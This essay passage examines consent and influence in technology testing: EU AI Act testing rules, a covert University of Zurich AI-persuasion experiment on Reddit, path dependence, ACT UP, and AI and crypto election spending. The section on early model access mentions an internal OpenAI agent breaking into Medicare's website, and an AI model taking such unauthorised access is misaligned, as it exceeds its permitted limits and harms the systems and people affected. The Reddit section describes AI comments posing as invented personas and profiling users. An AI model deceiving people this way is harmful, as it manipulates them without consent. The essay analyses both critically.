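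Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires participants to give informed consent before a test. The developer must tell them the test's purpose, how long they will take part, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and that they may refuse or withdraw. It must also describe any "possible inconvenience". The list does not explicitly include possible harm, a surprising omission for people used to medical consent forms.

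A job applicant may also doubt how free the choice is. The law forbids penalising someone who withdraws, but an applicant who refuses and doesn't get the job has little way of knowing why.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 141* lists an exception to consent for law enforcement where asking for it would make the test impossible. In such cases, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards. Read literally, this rule would stop police who are testing software that predicts reoffending from using a prediction against anyone. That is a strong safeguard if they obey it. But developers register law enforcement tests in a non-public part of the EU database, so people whom the police never asked may also never find out that they were part of a test.

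In 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Technical standards were late, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one had appeared by October 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 60 and 61, on real-world testing and consent |
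| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, benefits and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Act requires consent from job applicants when a company is testing a hiring tool, but not when an employer uses one that is already on sale. After December 2027, employers will have to tell applicants about the tool but still won't need their agreement. The consent rule therefore stops protecting people once a product goes on sale, although early risk often continues for years afterward.

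The amendments also added *Article 60a* to the EU AI Act, letting national governments allow tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026). The consent rule carries over to these tests, but the requirement that decisions be reversible does not, perhaps because the effects of a car failing to brake can't be reversed. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test, which clearly includes a passenger in an experimental car but arguably excludes a pedestrian such as Elaine Herzberg. If pedestrians are excluded, testers don't need their consent.

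### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI could change people's minds on Change My View, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI models from accounts that appeared to belong to people. Nobody on the forum knew, although its rules required users to disclose AI-written comments.

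In some comments, the model posed as an invented person, such as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model read a user's past posts and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the first could tailor its argument. The researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

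In the draft results, tailored AI comments won a delta 18% of the time, untailored ones 17%, and comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's style 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. The AI rates are much higher, but many ordinary users may have spent only a minute on their replies, so the comparison doesn't show that AI beats a person who is trying hard. The small difference between tailored and untailored comments suggests that guessing people's personal details, one of the most objectionable parts of the study, added very little.

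The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. Many users were furious. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong". A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

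There was a serious case for the study. Propagandists can run the same bots without telling anyone, so the public has an interest in knowing how well such bots work. People who know they may be arguing with a machine are likely to respond differently. The researchers also said they had read every comment before posting it to screen out harmful ones. For most users, the harm was probably no worse than that of arguing with a stranger who was lying.

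Some well-regarded research also deceives people without their consent. For a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious CVs to American employers. CVs with typically white names received 50% more replies than identical ones with typically Black names. Asking the employers first would have ruined the test. Those employers lost a few minutes each, and they had power over applicants, who had a strong interest in the results. But the Reddit users had no such power. They had come to talk to other people, often about personal matters, and the researchers lied to them about whether they were doing so.

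The better objection, based on the first of van de Poel's conditions, is that the researchers had other ways of learning. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 people to debate either a person or an AI model, and found that the model was often more persuasive when it had personal information about its opponent. The moderators mentioned that OpenAI had tested models on arguments from the same forum without posting anything there.

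Neither method reproduces a real conversation on a real forum, but the researchers could have come close by asking members to agree that some replies over the next six months might come from AI under a false identity. Psychologists call this authorised deception. The volunteers would have been a little more suspicious than usual and might have differed from other members, so the results would have been somewhat less realistic. But the study would probably have been published.

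The EU's consent rule would probably not have covered this study, because it applies to high-risk systems, and a bot that argues about everyday topics counts as one only if its purpose is to influence votes. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has generally required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Ethics committees mostly review university research, so a company could have run a similar test to improve its product without having to show it to an outside committee.

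### When individual consent is impossible

If a technology affects millions of people, someone will have to decide on behalf of many who never agreed. Martin and Schinzinger suggested a proxy group whose members share the interests and risks of the people they represent. Van de Poel notes that they left it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would give each member a veto, while a majority decision would not really be consent, though it may still be a good way to respect people's autonomy.

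Researchers in emergency medicine have tried representation. Since 1996 American regulators have allowed some trials on patients who are too badly injured to consent, if the researchers first consult the local community and publicise the study. Between 2003 and 2006, trauma centres used this rule to test a blood substitute called PolyHeme on people in danger of bleeding to death. Anyone who objected could opt out by wearing a bracelet. The trial enrolled 714 patients, and 13.4% of those assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the product never reached the market.

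The bracelet protected only people who had heard of the study and were willing to wear one every day. The consultation let residents comment but gave them no vote. A benefits agency that wanted to represent its claimants properly could choose a panel of them by lot, because volunteers for a panel on AI would probably include too many enthusiasts and campaigners. It could also pay the members for their time and let them suspend the system.

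Compensation can cover people who had no say. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by common childhood vaccines from a fund, without requiring them to prove the manufacturer was at fault. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar levy could work for some AI products. If a product seriously harmed one user in 10,000 and fair compensation was $50,000, a levy of $5 per user would cover the payments. A developer that could prove a lower rate of harm might pay less, which would give it a reason to look for harms and record them.

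A fund can pay only for harm that somebody can identify. The vaccine programme lists injuries and presumes the vaccine caused them if they appear within a set time. An unlawful debt or a wrongly refused benefit would be fairly easy to add to such a list, but it would be harder to add years of slightly worse advice or a graduate job that never existed. Money also can't undo some injuries, and families who lost someone during Robodebt would be unlikely to accept a payment as a substitute for being asked.

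A right to leave comes closest to individual consent because each person can use it without persuading anyone else, but it depends on a workable alternative. A claimant who may ask for a human caseworker has a real choice if the caseworker takes two weeks, and much less of one if the wait is six months and the rent is due. The right also becomes less valuable as a technology spreads. Someone who objects to being screened by AI can apply elsewhere if one employer in ten uses it, but has few places left to apply if nine in ten do.

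## How going first turns into influence

People who come late to a technology often find that others have already settled how it works. The first employers to buy an AI screening system, for example, can ask the supplier to change it, whereas applicants who meet it years later have little say. The worry about this rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who use a technology early learn about it sooner, and they help to shape its design and its rules.
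2. These advantages compound over time.
3. First adopters are better buffered or less cautious than most people.
4. Influence over the technology therefore shifts towards people unlike those it affects.

Early users sometimes shape what everyone else gets. In January 2023, American regulators cleared Tidepool Loop, an insulin-dosing app that grew out of Loop, a system patients had built themselves. But those patients don't fit the rest of the argument very well. They went first because ordinary treatment wasn't good enough, so they wanted much the same things as the patients who came later. The richest farmers in Cancian's studies and well-paid chatbot users fit better because they went first by choice, and people who do that are likely to be more optimistic than average.

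### How an early lead compounds

The economist Brian Arthur spent much of the 1980s studying how chance events can decide which of several technologies wins. In his preface to *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* (1994), he recalls that in 1981 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen introduced him to the Pólya urn, a simple model of how an early lead grows.

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two reds and one blue, so the next ball has a two in three chance of being red. The share of red balls jumps around at first and then settles down. Hand notes in *History Matters* that, at the start, every final share is equally likely.

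On average, a draw doesn't change the share of red balls. With two reds and one blue, for example, the share rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3. The expected final share therefore always equals the current share. After the first draw, it is 2/3 if the ball was red and 1/3 if it was blue, a difference of 1/3. The colour of the nth draw changes the expected final share by 1/(n + 2), because the urn then holds n + 2 balls. For the hundredth draw, this is 1/102, or about one percentage point.

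An early lead is also hard to reverse, even though neither color is better than the other. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. If 60 of the first 100 draws are red, the chance is about 98%.

Arthur found the urn too restrictive, because the chance of drawing a colour always equals its share. In a real market, a technology with two thirds of the users might attract nearly all the new ones. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski proved in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987) that more general urns also settle down, at shares they tend to return to after a small disturbance. In one of Hand's examples, a colour with two thirds of the balls has an 84% chance of being drawn next, instead of 67%. That urn soon fills almost entirely with one colour. This is a simple picture of lock-in, where early choices become hard to change.

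In Arthur's best-known model, people differ in which technology they prefer. In a version by Puffert, an economic historian, some users initially value technology A at 10 and B at 8, while others value them the other way round. A technology's value to everyone rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B are better off choosing A, and B gets no new users.

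The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can foresee such a trap. If B would be better for everyone in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. Puffert replies that this requires someone to know early on that B will turn out better. People often won't know that when a technology's risks are still largely unknown.

The urn model also leaves out anyone powerful enough to add many balls at once. Suppose the urn holds 61 reds and 41 blues after 100 draws, and a large company or a government then adds 100 blues. Blue's share jumps from 40% to 70%. So an early lead is worth most when later entrants are small and act separately.

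### Engineers who set the internet's defaults

In April 1969 Steve Crocker, a graduate student in Los Angeles, wrote the first of a series of notes about how Arpanet's computers should communicate. He called it a "Request for Comments" so as not to sound presumptuous. Engineers still publish internet standards under that name.

In the late 1970s Vint Cerf and his colleagues chose a format for internet addresses that allows about 4.3 billion of them. Arpanet then had roughly a hundred computers, so this looked like plenty. Cerf has said he thought he was designing an experiment. The central pool of unassigned addresses ran out in 2011, and many homes and offices now use a single address for all their devices.

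Changing the rules was easy while the network was small. The Defense Department ordered Arpanet's users to switch to the new internet protocols by 1 January 1983, when the network had only a few hundred computers, and most of them had switched within months. In the 1990s, engineers published a replacement with far more addresses. Almost three decades later, only about half of Google's users connect with it, because a website that dropped the old protocol would lose everyone who still depends on it.

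Some early users also got a valuable asset. MIT received about 16 million IP addresses, far more than it needed, when nobody expected a shortage. In 2017 it began selling 8 million, some of them to Amazon.

The email standard of 1982 is a better example of people shaping a technology for others unlike them. It let senders claim to be writing from any address. This mattered little among researchers, but twenty years later it let scammers send pensioners forged messages that appeared to come from their banks. Engineers have since added ways to check where a message came from, but these work only if both the sending and receiving sides set them up.

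None of this required wealth or bad intentions. The engineers took part because they understood the network and were paid to work on it. They also left later users an unusually open system, in which anyone could start a website without asking permission. On the whole, later users were probably lucky in who went first. Still, the engineers designed for the users they knew, and the results became much harder to fix once billions of other people had joined.

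### AIDS activists and the drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States started with much less. Most had neither great wealth nor political office, and many were dying. AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, reached the market in March 1987, the same month activists in New York founded the protest group ACT UP.

On 11 October 1988, at least 1,000 protesters tried to shut down the headquarters of the FDA, the American drug regulator, and police arrested about 150 of them. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reports that eight days later the agency announced a plan to let some promising drugs for deadly diseases skip the final phase of testing. The agency could hardly have devised the plan in eight days, so the protest may have affected the plan's timing more than its contents.

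Accounts differ on how much the activists changed. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits ACT UP with winning changes that widened access to experimental drugs and sped up approval by two or more years. David Kessler, who took over the FDA in 1990, later seemed to suggest that the agency would eventually have approved the drugs anyway. Peter Staley, a prominent member of ACT UP, told the HIV magazine POZ that this was one-sided. He said many of the reforms came before Kessler's time, including one that ACT UP had designed itself. This "parallel track" let patients who could not join a trial take an experimental drug while the trial continued.

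The activists also had powerful allies. Drug companies and senior regulators already wanted lighter regulation, and early access suited them, so it is hard to say how much the protests sped up approval. Changes in how researchers ran trials are easier to credit to the activists, because companies and regulators had not been pressing for them.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how AIDS activists became credible to scientists. They learned the technical language, with help from people such as Iris Long, a retired chemist who taught ACT UP members how drug trials worked. They persuaded officials that they spoke for patients. They also combined ethical arguments with scientific ones. For example, they argued that excluding people who took other medicines, as many trials did, was unfair to the sick and made the results less useful, since most AIDS patients took several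 drugs. Some statisticians already agreed, so the activists could take a side in an existing debate.

AIDS patients' strongest advantage was that researchers could not run a trial without them. In the first large trial of AZT, some participants had their capsules tested to see whether they were placebos, and some shared the drug with others. Patients who objected to a trial's terms could ruin its data this way. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's institute for infectious diseases, admits in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career* that the traditional rigid approach was "ill-suited" to HIV and that the activists knew it. By the early 1990s, activists sat on the committees that planned government AIDS trials.

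Faster access did not always serve patients well. About 16,000 people took the drug ddI through the parallel track. Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members founded in 1992, later argued that a much larger trial could have shown in six months, instead of three years, whether ddI worked. An ACT UP veteran writes in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that members quickly saw that access alone would not save them and that they needed rigorous evidence.

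The activists were not typical patients either. Many of the best-known treatment experts in ACT UP were educated white men, and Staley had been a bond trader. They had more time, education and contacts than most people with HIV. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* notes that activists also pushed officials to recognise how AIDS appeared in women and in people who injected drugs, but that these efforts succeeded only later.

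Even so, ACT UP is strong evidence against the idea that only people buffered from the risks gain influence by going first. Its members wanted trials that worked because their own lives depended on the results.

### Crypto money and Fairshake

Crypto companies used money instead, funding a super PAC called Fairshake that launched in 2023. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) lists Fairshake's chief backers as the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

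The money therefore came mainly from companies, not from the hobbyists who mined bitcoins in 2010. But much of it depended on starting early. Ripple's founders created 100 billion units of a cryptocurrency called XRP in 2012 and gave 80 billion to the company. Coinbase, founded the same year, charges customers to trade, so it could earn money from late buyers even when those buyers made a loss.

In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who wanted stricter rules for crypto, and he lost. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The next year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value. By October 2025 crypto committees had built up about $263 million for the midterms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Political Machine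 Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025). That was slightly more than the oil and gas industry spent on the 2024 elections.

The midterms went much worse for them. The committees spent more than $170 million (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). About $64 million went to the Senate race in Ohio, where Brown ran again and won. In September, the Senate had already blocked the Clarity Act, the wider set of crypto rules the industry wanted.

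A Fairshake spokesman still claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. According to the technology writer Molly White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Someone who chose sides in those 18 races by tossing a coin would win at least 10 about 41% of the time. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

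Even so, Fairshake's money may have made some races closer than they would have been. A politician may also change a vote to avoid becoming a target, which wouldn't show up in election results. But White argues that this fear gave the committee much of its power, and politicians now have less reason to be afraid. The stablecoin law is still in force, which supports the claim by Stuart Alderoty, Ripple's top lawyer, that the industry is far better off than it was two years ago. Crypto's early wealth bought access and at least one friendly law, but it didn't give the industry lasting control.

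### Who gets the newest AI models first

AI companies are usually the first users of their own models. The agent that broke into Medicare's website, for example, was an internal OpenAI system. Engineers at these companies can also use a new model to help build the next one, which can directly compound an early lead. If a company finished a new model every six months and used each one internally for three months before releasing it, its staff would be a generation ahead of its customers half the time.

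Sometimes selected outsiders get access next. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. When the company announced the model in April, it decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, it gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

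There is a good case for this order, because a general release would have helped criminals as well as defenders, and repairing a flaw in a popular browser protects everyone who uses it. But Anthropic, a private company, decided whose software came first, and it mostly chose organisations that were already large or technically strong. Those organisations could also learn how to work with a more capable model before their competitors. A small hospital with unusual software had to wait, although it might have been less able to survive an attack.

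### Do experienced users get more from AI?

An early start would also matter if people improved with practice. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months had about a 10% higher success rate than newer users, even after adjusting for task and country. This is some evidence of learning, but Claude itself rated which conversations succeeded, and people who did badly may have stopped using it. Such dropout could produce nearly as large a gap without any learning. If half of newcomers succeed 60% of the time, the other half succeed 70% of the time, and the weaker half quits, the remaining users will have a success rate about 8% higher than the newcomers' average of 65%.

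Other evidence suggests that AI narrows some gaps. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, who solved about 15% more problems per hour on average after gaining access to an AI assistant. New and less skilled workers gained the most and the most experienced gained little, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best workers already did. The study compared workers by their experience in the job, not with AI, so both findings could be true. Newcomers to a trade may benefit most from AI, and those among them who have used AI for longer may do better.

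Skill with AI may not last as long as a skill like typing. Early chatbot users learned wording tricks that later models made unnecessary. In the urn, that would mean removing some old balls each time a new model came out, which would make an early lead easier to overturn.

London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* describes research on automation in general. When only the most advanced firms automate further, they tend to make more profit, and workers' share of income falls. When lagging firms catch up, wages rise across the industry, because the least productive firms set the wage floor that other employers have to beat. If AI works the same way, early adopters' lead harms workers most when other firms don't catch up.

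### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry copied Fairshake's methods. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI committees spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

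Marc Andreessen's career is an example of how success in one new technology can pay for influence over the next. He helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular in 1993. He and Ben Horowitz later gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and their firm was also one of Fairshake's main backers.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York politician who co-wrote a state AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that they spent $21.3 million on that race, 42% of their primary spending. Public First supported Bores and outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally.

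By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that this was a response to public hostility towards AI. The largest sum spent on those races backed a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

The donors were mostly people who build AI or invest in it. A lawyer who started using ChatGPT in 2022 gained no comparable influence, so using a technology early matters much less here than owning part of it. Owners can disagree, however, and Public First's support for stronger safeguards may help people who are exposed to AI. Those people had little money of their own to spend. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and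 activists, spent $612,000 against a Republican candidate in North Carolina who then lost. That is less than 1% of the AI committees' total.

### What can undo an early lead

Companies that enter a market late can free-ride on what the pioneers learned, and can often overtake them. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records to study 50 kinds of product and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The firms leading the market early in its growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Earlier research had made pioneers look much stronger, partly because it relied on firms that had survived.

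Similarly, the best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading companies' best public models by months, not years. A firm that waits can therefore get most of today's abilities fairly soon, often at a lower price. This is a strong objection to the idea that early users of AI will stay ahead in skill or productivity. The objection is weaker where a few months can decide the outcome, such as when attackers and defenders are looking for the same security flaw. Downloading a model also doesn't provide other sources of influence, such as a seat on a standards committee or $25 million to spend on an election.

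Pioneers can also lose their influence after an accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis the year after one of them dragged a woman along a street. But much of Cruise's influence over driverless cars presumably passed to Waymo, another pioneer, rather than to pedestrians.

A government can move many people to a new standard at once. In 1967 Sweden switched all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night, after years of preparation. But it is hard to know when to act. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they understand the harm, change has become expensive. In 1983, for example, the Defense Department could order a few hundred computers to switch protocols, but nobody was yet worrying about forged messages that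 claimed to come from banks.

These objections show that early influence is far from permanent. Firms lose their lead more easily than standards do, because a customer can switch suppliers alone, but switching standards requires many people to move together. For AI, this suggests paying less attention to which company is ahead this year and more to choices that others will build on, such as how AI agents prove whom they act for or what records they keep.

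### What people harmed by AI would need

AI users can already get a company to change course. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people complained that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. The complaints came mostly from users who loved GPT-4o, while the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager who died by suicide, had to sue OpenAI to be heard.

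People with AIDS had several advantages that most people harmed by AI lack. They could learn from a blood test that they had the virus, and many belonged to a community that already had its own newspapers and organisations. They could also take their demands to an agency with the power to grant them. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system may not know that AI was involved, and is unlikely to know anyone else rejected in the same way.

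A first step would be to tell people when AI has affected a decision about them and give them the records they need to challenge it. Robodebt's victims at least received a letter, but they needed each other's accounts to see the pattern and lawyers to make the government answer. Volunteers set up a website where people could compare their experiences, and legal aid lawyers helped Deanna Amato take her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019, four years after the scheme began, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

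They would also need something that developers or employers can't easily do without. Hollywood's writers had this in 2023, when about 11,500 of them went on strike for 148 days and the studios agreed, among other things, not to require writers to use AI. They won this before AI had replaced many of them, which is unusual for people exposed to a new technology. Benefit claimants can't strike, and a company won't miss one person who stops using its chatbot. It might miss a large group who stopped together or refused to let it train on their conversations.

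Where people have no such power, the law would have to provide it, for example by requiring an agency to get approval from a panel of claimants before it expands an automated system. Medicine has a model for such a panel. *How Patients Can Contribute to the Assessments of Health Technologies* describes community advisory boards, which usually have 10 to 20 patients or carers. Patient organisations appoint the members, who run the board themselves and advise developers on questions such as how to design a trial or report side effects. For AI, someone would have to pay for independent organisations of users and claimants, and for technical experts who can do for them what Iris Long did for ACT UP.
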